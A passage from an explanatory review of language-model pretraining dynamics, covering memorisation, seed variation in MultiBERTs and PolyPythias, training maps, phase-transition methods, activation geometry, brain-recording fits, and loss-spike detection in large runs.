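| 12B checkpoint | 90B | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 300B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
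| 12B checkpoint | 174B | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 258B | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

A checkpoint's recall passes 0.9 only after 86% of the training compute has been used. For similar compute, the smaller finished model has higher recall. Biderman and colleagues found the same in their wider comparison: above about 10% of the full run's compute, the smallest model trained with a given amount of compute was the best predictor. An early draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error. The 2026 *Position* paper still says that checkpoints predict better than smaller finished models, but the corrected figures don't support this when compute is taken into account.

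The precision figures also show that, at the end of training, the 12B model could still repeat about 92% of the sequences it could repeat after 47 billion tokens. Such high retention is compatible with forgetting if most of these sequences are common passages that kept appearing in the training data.

Small models predict the overall pattern of memorisation in large ones, though they are unreliable guides in other respects. Lesci and colleagues found that the 410M model's memorisation profile, meaning the memorisation effect for each group of texts at each checkpoint, closely resembled the 12B model's. A developer can therefore use a small run to estimate how quickly a large model will forget, but not to predict which texts it will keep, a question the *Position* paper lists as still open.

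### When models learn facts

A model can answer a factual question correctly without being able to reproduce any sentence that states the answer, so the 32-token test doesn't measure factual knowledge. The Pythia paper tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each checkpoint of the deduplicated models, Biderman and colleagues counted how often the names and other key terms in a question and its answer had appeared in the training text so far. They then checked whether the model answered more accurately when the count was higher.

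Up to step 65,000 (136 billion tokens), how often something was mentioned in the training data made no visible difference to how well models answered questions about it. After that, models with at least 2.8B parameters did better on questions about frequently mentioned things, while smaller models mostly didn't. Performance on multiplication problems was similarly linked to how often a number had occurred, and the performance gap between problems with the most and least frequent numbers widened during training.

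Step 65,000 is far later than the first induction heads or the steep rise in subject–verb agreement, which come within the first few billion tokens. But it doesn't mark when Pythia learned its facts, because a model has to answer some questions correctly before frequency can affect its accuracy. Models below 1B parameters rarely got the arithmetic right, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt. The smallest model to show the effect is the 2.8B one, whose corpus may be mislabelled. If it is, the counts for that model are wrong.

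To establish properly when a model learned a fact, one would have to ask it the same question at successive checkpoints and compare its answers with when the fact appeared in training. Hubble's biographies suit this well because they contain details a model can't guess, such as random identifiers, and the researchers know how many copies of each biography they inserted.

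## How different are runs that start from different random seeds?

MultiBERTs and PolyPythias each repeat one training recipe with many seeds, so they can show how much a result varies between runs. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so a difference between two runs could come from either or both. To separate the two effects, a study has to change one and keep the other fixed.

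### Scores and biases in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 MultiBERTs, which means training it a little further, on a set of language-understanding benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all 25 at recognising paraphrased questions and did worse than all 25 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Chance and small differences in the training setup may both have contributed to these two exceptions.

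Gender bias varied much more between seeds than accuracy did. In the Winogender test, the model reads sentences about 60 occupations and has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. The bias score, which is the correlation between the model's gender preference for each occupation and the real share of men and women in it, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A test of a single BERT could therefore have found almost no bias or a strong one.

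Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each model for another 50,000 steps (up to 6.6 billion tokens) on text with randomly swapped pronouns. To judge whether this worked, they had to allow for two kinds of luck: which 25 seeds they happened to train, and which 60 occupations happened to be in the test. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates both by resampling:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
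2. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
3. Score each drawn seed on the drawn occupations, and average the scores.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The average in step 3 is

θ̂* = (1/n) · Σⱼ L̂*(S*ⱼ)

where S*ⱼ is the j-th drawn seed, L̂* is its score on the drawn test items and n is the number of seeds. The spread of the 1,000 values of θ̂* estimates how far the measured average could be from the average over all possible seeds and test items.

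For a before-and-after comparison, the researcher uses the same draws for both versions of the model and records the difference each time. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign. Here the extra training lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26, with p = 0.001.

A second comparison shows why chance variation in both the seeds and the occupations matters. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, and their average bias score was even lower, at 0.19. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, but resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. So the data don't establish that training on altered text from the start works better than adding it at the end.

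Small effects can change sign with the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three seeds to test whether a model benefits from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. The bracket training raised scores on a set of downstream tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on BLiMP, the grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the BLiMP scores of models trained only on ordinary text differed by 1.6 points across seeds.

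### The same score from different answers

In the PolyPythias models, accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks is consistent across the ten seeds of each size, with the exception of two runs at 410M. But runs with nearly the same accuracy often choose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

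Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if each chose independently. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose that two models answer 80 questions with four options each, and that both spread their answers evenly over the options. Then p_e is 0.25. These invented results give both models the same accuracy:

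| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 32 |
| Only model 1 right | 8 |
| Only model 2 right | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 18 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 14 |

Each model gets 40 of 80 questions right. They give the same answer on 32 + 18 = 50 questions, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.625 and κ = (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. The two models would disagree on 30 questions despite having identical scores.

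Van der Wal and colleagues found roughly that level. When they compared each run with the seed 0 run of the same size, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 (21 billion tokens) and stayed there until the end of training.

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak in agreement came from the models all choosing the same wrong default answer, rather than from shared knowledge. That would fit models that still rely heavily on word frequencies. Agreement then fell while accuracy rose.

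For comparing recipes, one PolyPythias run gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether a model of that size and recipe will get a particular question right. Some of the disagreement between runs probably comes from near ties. Many of the questions are hard for these small models, and when two options are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can switch the model's choice, which κ counts as a full disagreement.

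A model's answers also change during a run. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, the κ between a checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the same run was about 0.5, similar to the agreement between two finished runs. It rose after that.

The measures of gender bias also varied widely between PolyPythias seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to poor tests, with too few or badly written items, and doubt that the models themselves differ so much. That explanation doesn't fully apply to MultiBERTs, where Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each BERT to separate the sources of variation and found that the pretraining seed still contributed a lot.

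The same pattern can appear during training in different runs but vary considerably in strength. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that 160M models temporarily do worse than chance on a test involving a repeated name. This dip appeared in all nine PolyPythias runs examined, but the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. The seed also affects which attention heads come to specialise in word senses.

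### Two runs that stand out

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for bad runs by comparing each run's final accuracy with the average of the ten seeds of the same size, on four tasks that all the sizes handle better than chance. They counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the average on any of the tasks. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

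The threshold alone would be weak evidence. It applies to 200 scores (50 runs on four tasks), and ordinary variation would probably push a handful of them past two standard deviations. The rule can also miss bad runs, because they increase the standard deviation used to judge them. For example, if two of ten runs were equally poor and the other eight were identical, each poor run would be exactly two standard deviations below the average, however poor it was. Van der Wal and colleagues call the rule a simple heuristic and note that a formal test would need more tasks. The case for treating the two actual runs as outliers rests on the loss curves, where the same seeds stand out without any use of the accuracy scores.

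Seed 4 is the worse of the two runs. Statistics of the weights also separate both runs from the other eight, and in a regression on those statistics, seed 4 is about 2.8 standard deviations below average and seed 3 is about 0.6 below.

A single run at 410M could not have shown whether a weak result came from the training recipe or from an accident in that run. If the original Pythia-410M had been one of these two runs, it would have looked like a failure of scaling. Similarly, Michaelov and colleagues left out one of the Mistral project's five 345M GPT-2 runs because of a known fault.

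### Runs grow alike, then apart

Kappa only registers which option a model prefers. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probability distributions over the next token. They define convergence as the negative of the average KL divergence between two models θ and θ′ that differ only in their seed:

convergence = −E[ KL( p_θ(· | context) ‖ p_θ′(· | context) ) ]

The average is over pairs of seeds and contexts. A value of 0 means the runs make identical predictions, and more negative values mean their predictions differ more.

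They found four phases in the PolyPythias models:

| Phase | Steps | Tokens | Change between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | up to 34M | Hardly any; every run gives all tokens similar probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 34M to 0.54B | Runs become much more alike as they adopt the word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 0.54B to 4.2B | Runs move apart as they begin to use context |
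| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | from 4.2B | Larger models slowly become more alike |

The boundaries are approximate, particularly the last one, because the study used checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 and nothing in between.

The third phase is surprising, because the loss of every model keeps falling while it lasts. Two models can both get closer to real text and still move further from each other. Suppose that real text continues some phrase with "tea" 45% of the time, "coffee" 45% and "the" 10%:

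| | "tea" | "coffee" | "the" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, early | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.0 bits |
| Model 1, later | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 bits |
| Model 2, later | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.6 bits |

Early on, the models make identical, poor predictions. Later, both have learned that a drink comes next, and their loss has almost halved. But one now favors tea and the other coffee, so the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.63 bits. With more training, both might assign about 45% probability to each drink, which would make their predictions similar again.

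Runs of the larger models move closer together, and more quickly the larger the model. Runs of the smallest models stay about as far apart as they were after the third phase, and so finish training roughly as far apart as when their weights were random. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before it can learn a stable distribution.

Reconvergence starts around the time that in-context learning improves and induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues think induction heads may help stabilise the models' predictions, though the evidence is only that the two happen together. The learning-rate warm-up also ends near this point, and they warn that the warm-up may affect the phases.

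#### Which words the runs agree on

The first two phases look much the same for every kind of word, as one would expect of models that don't use context yet. In the third phase, the runs soon stop diverging on frequent tokens and their agreement remains fairly high, but on rare tokens they diverge so much that they agree less at the end of training than they did before it started.

Runs also agree more about function words, such as "the", "they", "of" and "might", than about nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the 410M models, agreement on nouns ended no higher than at step 0, and for some kinds of noun it was lower. Agreement on verbs was better, although it was lower for forms such as "walking" and "taken" than for simple present and past forms.

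Most function words are frequent, so the two patterns could be the same one. A regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size still supported both. Frequency began to matter around step 256, when the third phase starts.

Runs agreed strongly about tokens that had very low surprisal at the end of training. Above about 1 bit of surprisal, runs converged about as much on extremely surprising tokens as on moderately surprising ones.

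#### Other tests and other models

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, where they compared how runs divide their probability between the two sentences of each pair. Trott reports a similar pattern for the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". The correlation between seeds' preferences rose sharply after 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, dipped, and then rose again in the larger models. This rise comes later than the one in Fehlauer and colleagues' general measure, which makes sense because a model can't make this choice from word frequencies.

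The public MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases of the pattern, but they are consistent with the second half, a divergence followed by a slow reconvergence.

The main results also come from a small sample. To save compute, Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and 4,662 tokens of English text and code from the Pile's validation set. The results for rare tokens and for individual parts of speech use only a fraction of those tokens. The 410M group includes seed 3, one of the two outliers, which is in four of the ten pairs. An unstable run would most likely make the 410M models look less alike, so the finding that larger models reconverge probably holds, but the size of the effect is less certain.

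### Initial weights or data order?

Researchers first separated the effects of initial weights and data order in fine-tuning, where runs take little compute. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports results for every combination of a set of initializations of BERT's final classification layer and a set of data orders. On all four tasks, scores varied almost as much when only one of the two changed as when both did.

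Pretraining shows a similar pattern, at least for the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300M model on a fixed corpus of 200 million tokens, with five runs for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. If their variances added, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Changing either one seems to be enough to make runs diverge, and changing the other as well adds little. Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the small differences between the three figures aren't meaningful.

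PolyPythias has public checkpoints that were meant to allow the same separation. Besides the ten main runs, the 160M size has three extra runs labelled as changing only the data order and three labelled as changing only the initial weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the second group doesn't match its label. The three runs have new random weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights are exactly those of the original Pythia-160M, which suggests that something reset them. They also share its data order.

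These runs still ended up different from the original. The evidence suggests that Adam's running averages still contained the first gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the three runs were about as far from the original Pythia-160M in weight distance as the runs with a new data order.

The fault affects studies that relied on the labels. *Copying Before Suppression* counts the three runs as evidence that the dip survives a change of initial weights, but the runs can't show this. Two of them had identical starting weights and data, yet their accuracy at the bottom of the dip was 29.0% and 35.7%, so some of the variation between seeds can arise without a difference in either. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) also used the runs to examine the effects of initial weights and data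 order separately. Its main finding, which doesn't depend on that analysis, is that literary text does more to move a model towards its final weights early in training, and scientific and technical text does more later. This held broadly across 18 Pythia and PolyPythias configurations, including ordinary runs with new seeds.

For a proper comparison, Tang and colleagues retrained two 160M models with new initial weights and the original data order. To test similarity, they trained one model, the teacher, to favour a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on these numbers and checked whether it picked up the preference. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered that preferences can transfer this way, had found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

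| Teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of the animal's name relative to a matched control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The preference can spread even between models that share neither initial weights nor data order, but sharing initial weights helps much more than sharing data order. So two runs that start from the same weights seem to keep some internal similarity through the end of training, even when equal variation in their losses does not show it.

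The comparison is imperfect because the retrained models were trained on eight GPUs and the originals on 32. Tang and colleagues checked how much this matters by retraining Pythia-160M with its original seed, data order and version of the training code. The preference passed between this copy and the original only about as strongly as between two models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

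## How many stages do different methods find in pretraining?

Each turning point described so far belongs to one ability or one measurement, such as subject–verb agreement or the distance between seeds. Several groups have tried to divide a whole training run into stages without starting from one ability. They look for boundaries in the weights, in the text a model writes, in its activations, or in how well those activations predict recordings of human brains. They report two to five stages, and the count of five follows from a number the researchers set in advance.

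### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues divide the PolyPythias runs into stages using only the weights. They use a training map, a technique that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, to label each of a run's 154 checkpoints with one of a small set of states. The map takes 14 numbers per checkpoint as input.

1. For each checkpoint, they compute 14 statistics of the weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its output). These include the average size of the weights, their variance and their singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions.
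2. They rescale each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each model size, because the method is sensitive to scale.
3. They fit a hidden Markov model to the runs of that size. It assumes that at every checkpoint a run is in one of K unseen states, that each state tends to produce certain values of the statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one.
4. They label each checkpoint with a state.

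For statistics x and states s at checkpoints 1 to T, the model gives the probability

p(x₁…x_T, s₁…s_T) = π(s₁) · p(x₁ | s₁) · Πₜ A(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) · p(xₜ | sₜ), for t = 2 to T

Here π gives the probability of starting in each state, and A(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which state produced each checkpoint and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates.

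Van der Wal and colleagues set the number of states, K, to five for every model size so that they could compare sizes. The procedure doesn't determine K, though five was near the optimum of a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. So a run that visits each of the five states once, in order, has four transitions regardless of what happened in training.

The steps below are averages over the seeds of each size, and the token counts are calculated from those averages. The 410M row excludes the two outlier runs.

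| Size | State 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5k (10B tokens) | 38k (80B) | 72k (151B) | 108k (226B) |
| 31M | 7k (15B) | 42k (88B) | 69k (145B) | 104k (218B) |
| 70M | 6k (13B) | 28k (59B) | 58k (122B) | 94k (197B) |
| 160M | 2k (4.2B) | 18k (38B) | 61k (128B) | 100k (210B) |
| 410M | 18k (38B) | 35k (73B) | 73k (153B) | 114k (239B) |

In models of up to 160M parameters, the timing of moves between states varies little across seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. At 410M, the move from state 0 to state 1 happens at step 18,000 on average, but the standard deviation is 22,600 steps, so the average describes a typical run poorly.

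The paper's text and table disagree on when the transitions happen, and the table is the better guide. In the table, no model size moves from state 1 to state 2 before step 18,000 on average, and the move to state 3 comes at step 58,000 or later. The text gives rounder figures, with one transition around step 1,000, two more between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000.

The transitions may not be abrupt either. In the 14M models they are 33,000, 34,000 and 36,000 steps apart, with 35,000 steps left after the last one. A five-state model would produce roughly even spacing like this if the statistics drifted steadily, because it has to assign every checkpoint to a state.

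Another analysis of Pythia weights partly supports the idea of a gradual drift. In *Basic facts about language models during training*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture tracked weight statistics in Pythia models of up to 1.4B parameters. The size of the weights in the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 (42 to 84 billion tokens), and then declined or levelled off. The researchers describe most such curves as surprisingly smooth.

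Some changes looked sudden. The distribution of attention weights went from a bell curve to one with many more extreme values at about step 20,000, and the same change happened in the feed-forward layers within the first few thousand steps. Conjecture describes two phases, one of rapid learning and one of slow refinement, but calls the idea "highly speculative". Analyses of weights from the same model family have therefore described both two stages and five.

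### What the maps reveal about failed runs

In 48 of the 50 PolyPythias runs, the map is a straight line through the states. The exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, the two runs that had loss spikes and poor accuracy. Both enter state 2 too early and never make the usual move to state 3. They jump to state 4 instead and later return to earlier states. Van der Wal and colleagues call such a return a fork.

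In the healthy runs, the size and variance of the weights fall by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations as the model moves from state 2 to state 3. In the failed runs, the variance of the singular values rises by 1.7 at the jump to state 4 and drops by 3.0 at the return to state 0. Accuracy drops sharply at the same time. The unusual states appear well before the accuracy scores get worse, so the maps might serve as an early warning.

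Van der Wal and colleagues also report that maps from small models can predict how well a 410M run turns out. To test this, they fitted the hidden Markov model to a smaller size and used it to label the checkpoints of the 410M runs. They then counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state, and used a linear regression to predict its final accuracy from the five counts. R² is the share of the variation between runs that the regression accounts for:

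R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z is a run's standardised accuracy averaged over four tasks, ẑ is the regression's prediction and z̄ is the mean. R² was 0.97 with the 31M and 70M models, 0.96 with the 160M model and 0.18 with the 14M model.

These figures come from only ten runs. The five counts always add up to 154, so the regression fits ten points with four free predictors and an intercept. Four predictors made of random noise would give an average R² of 4/9, or 0.44. The reported R² also measures the fit to those same ten runs, with no new runs to test it on.

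Most of the variation comes from the two failed runs, seeds 3 and 4, whose weights had visibly gone wrong. The paper lists a number for each run and calls these numbers coefficients, but they must be the predicted scores because they add up to zero and reproduce R². Seed 4 alone contributes about four-fifths of the variance in these scores. A single yes-or-no variable identifying seed 4 would give an R² of about 0.89, and adding one for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98. The regression can therefore fit well just by separating these two runs from the others.

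The sizes without failed runs are a check on this. When van der Wal and colleagues predicted accuracy from each size's own map, R² was 0.75 at 14M, 0.64 at 31M, 0.41 at 70M and 0.03 at 160M. Overall, these predictions were no better than those of random predictors. A developer also couldn't use the 410M result to stop a bad run early, because predictions from partial runs were not reliable before about step 120,000 of 143,000 (252 of 300 billion tokens).

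What survives is narrower but still useful: a model fitted to healthy small runs can recognise a broken larger one after the fact.

### Changes in the text a model writes

Physicists have methods for finding the temperature at which a material changes state without knowing in advance which property to watch. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of them to language models. Each checkpoint in a series generates 1,536 ten-token continuations of a prompt, and the method uses them to produce a curve whose peaks mark possible boundaries between stages.

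For every point between two neighbouring checkpoints, they pool the L checkpoints just before it and the L just after. They then calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a continuation x came from:

D = (1/2L) · Σ_side Σ_c E[2 · P(side | x) − 1]

The sums run over the two sides and the checkpoints c on each side, and the average E is over text that checkpoint c writes. D is 0 if the two sides write indistinguishable text, and 1 if the classifier never makes a mistake. For example, if each continuation is a single word, and the earlier checkpoints write "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% while the later ones do the reverse, then D = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.36.

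The method doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are correct, so it can detect changes that a benchmark would miss. But the researcher has to choose the prompts and L, and L sets the time scale of the changes the method detects.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. With L = 6, D peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000 (168 billion tokens), both for 20 passages of web text and for seven very short prompts such as "I" and "?". Arnold and colleagues also compared the distributions of attention weights in each layer. These changed most at the start and then, depending on the layer, near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. They think the attention change near step 80,000 may be related to the change in the text.

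With L = 1, the short prompts produced sharp peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Arnold and colleagues compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found that the output had changed at a single checkpoint, then returned almost to what it was before. They therefore treat the peaks as outliers rather than transitions. This leaves one candidate boundary after the start of training, at step 80,000, where there is also an outlier checkpoint.

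### The geometry of the activations

One can picture a token's activations in a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many of these dimensions a model really uses. Their input is the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 pieces of web text. From these they compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues σᵢ, which give the variance along each of the main directions. The effective number of directions is

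RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

If four directions each carry a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one carries 97% and the other three carry 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

The loss falls almost steadily during training, but RankMe falls, rises and falls again. Li and colleagues name three phases after this pattern:

- **Warmup.** While the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions. OLMo 2 7B writes repetitive text at this point.
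- **Entropy-seeking.** The activations spread out again, and RankMe grows two- to threefold.
- **Compression-seeking.** The variance concentrates in the dominant directions and RankMe declines.

They found the three-phase sequence in Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters and in the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models. They plot the phase boundaries but don't give step numbers. They note that longer runs may go through further rounds of expansion and compression, as seems to happen late in the 7B OLMo 2 run, so other runs could have more than three phases.

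The phases line up with some changes in behaviour. In Pythia models from 1B to 12B, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to answers with those from an n-gram model that always uses the longest preceding text found in the corpus. On TriviaQA questions, that text was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. The similarity between the two models' probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply only after that, whereas accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

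A test in the same paper suggests that the model does not concentrate its knowledge in the dominant directions. Pythia-1B scored 0.838 on SciQ. Removing the ten largest directions hardly changed the score (0.849), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

Li and colleagues found a possible cause by training a simplified linear model to predict classes, which stand for tokens. The model learned frequent classes first and spread out its representations. When rarer classes began to separate, it had to reuse existing directions, and the dominant ones grew fastest. The final compression appeared only when some classes were more frequent than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in real language models. OLMo 2 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.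 Li and colleagues leave extending this analysis to full transformers for future work. They also call their findings mainly correlational, because they haven't established that the changes in geometry cause the new abilities.

### Fit to brain recordings

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) compared model checkpoints with human brain activity. Six people watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of the brain called voxels. The researchers gave each checkpoint written descriptions of the scenes and trained a linear regression to predict each voxel's activity from the model's activations. They scored each checkpoint by the correlation between predicted and measured activity on recordings not used to train the regression.

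Alongside this score, they tracked accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU and the results of reversed probing, in which a linear model predicts each neuron's activation from the correct answer to a question. The main analysis covers the 7B OLMo 2, the July 2024 version of the 7B OLMo, and LLM-jp, a 7B model trained on Japanese and English. Amber served as a control. The study used 18 to 28 checkpoints per model.

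Nakagi and colleagues report three transitions at similar token counts:

| Tokens | Brain score | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1B to 10B | Rises suddenly | Rises suddenly |
| 10B to 300B | Falls | Stalls |
| Above 300B | Rises slightly | Rises sharply, as does the probing score |

The pattern appeared only in languages that a model had learned well, which were English and Japanese for LLM-jp and only English for the OLMo models. This difference is a useful control because a flaw in the recordings or the regression would probably affect both languages.

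Nakagi and colleagues interpret the early jump in accuracy as the point where models begin to follow instructions. The jump may show only that models have started to answer with A, B, C or D. The prompt asks for a single letter and the score counts exact matches, so a model that does this will get about a quarter of the MMLU questions right by guessing. Later training would then have to improve on guessing, which would also fit the long stall.

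The boundaries are less certain than the word "transition" suggests. The brain score declines slowly in absolute terms, since the range from 10 to 300 billion tokens is about as long as an entire Pythia run. The rise after 300 billion begins where the sampled checkpoints become sparse. The study used OLMo 2 checkpoints at 302 and 629 billion tokens and none in between, and the other models have a similar gap. The study also focused on the layers that changed most between checkpoints, which favours large jumps, though neighbouring layers gave similar results. The main curves show one participant, and the timing varied between participants.

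### The boundaries on one scale

The table puts these boundaries beside those from earlier sections. A dash means the study reports no boundary in that range, sometimes because it had no checkpoints there. For the geometry of activations, only the end of the warmup phase has an approximate date, based on van der Wal and colleagues' estimate that Pythia's learning rate stops rising around step 2,000.

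| Measure | Models | Below 1B tokens | 1B to 10B | 10B to 100B | Above 100B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unigram and bigram text | Pythia, 14M to 12B | 0.13B to 0.54B | 2.1B | – | – | Belrose and colleagues |
| Distance between seeds | PolyPythias | 0.03B, 0.54B | 4.2B | – | – | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| Induction heads | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | – | Soon after 2B | – | – | Tigges and colleagues |
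| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-1B | Rises after 0.13B | Levels off at 4B | – | – | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Linguistic probes | PolyPythias | – | Rise from 2.1B | Level off at 21B | – | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Training maps | 160M | – | 4.2B | 38B | 128B, 210B | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Training maps | 14M to 70M | – | – | 10B to 15B, 59B to 88B | 122B to 151B, 197B to 226B | van der Wal and colleagues |
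| Size of feed-forward weights | Pythia, up to 1.4B | – | – | Peaks at 42B to 84B | – | Conjecture |
| Text the model writes | Pythia | Start of run | – | – | 168B | Arnold and colleagues |
| Geometry of activations | Pythia | – | About 4B | – | – | Li and colleagues |
| Fit to brain recordings | OLMo, OLMo 2, LLM-jp | – | 1B to 10B | 10B | 300B | Nakagi and colleagues |
| Effect of frequent mentions on factual answers | Pythia, 2.8B and larger | – | – | – | 136B | Biderman and colleagues |

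Most of the measures change somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because nearly all of those rows come from Pythia or PolyPythias, which share one recipe and one learning-rate warm-up. The brain study is more independent because it uses other suites, but its range spans a factor of ten.

The later boundaries don't line up in the same way. The training maps for different model sizes place the move from state 1 to state 2 anywhere from 38 to 88 billion tokens. The change in Pythia's text at 168 billion tokens falls between the transitions of most training maps, and the brain study's last boundary falls where a Pythia run ends. Near matches among late boundaries are also weak evidence that the methods agree. In the 14M map, the transitions are about 35,000 steps apart, so any event between the first and the last is within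 about 18,000 steps (38 billion tokens) of a transition.

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for links between the transitions in their maps and the formation of circuits such as induction heads. Comparing seeds may not reveal such links, because the early transitions vary too little between seeds. For example, all ten 160M runs move from state 0 to state 1 at step 2,000. Researchers would have to intervene in training, for example by penalising the attention patterns of induction heads as Aoyama and Wilcox did, and check whether the transition still happens at the same step.

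## Which loss spikes and unstable runs are on public record?

The two failed PolyPythias runs had loss spikes, but training a replacement for a 410M-parameter model takes little compute. Developers of models a hundred times larger usually have to repair the existing run. Several have published what went wrong and what they tried, and one released the damaged checkpoints.

### Telling a spike from noise

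Training loss jitters from step to step, so developers need a rule for what counts as a spike. For *K2-V2*, the K2 team at the Institute of Foundation Models compared each step's loss with the recent past. If yₜ is the loss at step t, and W(t) is a trailing window covering about 1% of the run (some 12,500 steps for K2-V2), then

mₜ = median of the loss over W(t)

MADₜ = median of |yₛ − mₛ| over the steps s in W(t)

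zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures the usual size of the jitter, and the factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the noise follows a normal distribution. If the median loss is 2.00 and the MAD is 0.01, a loss of 2.05 has a z of 3.4 and counts as noise, while a loss of 2.10 has a z of 6.7 and counts as a spike. The rule uses medians because a few extreme values hardly move them, so a spike has little effect on the baseline it is measured against. Normal noise would cross the threshold less than once, on average, in K2-V2's 1.25 million steps.

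A loss spike can be far larger than the usual fluctuation without doing much damage. In the 375B *K2-Horizon* run, the loss once jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected. At step 84,114 (2.8T tokens), however, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the rise began. The team discarded those steps and resumed from step 82,001.

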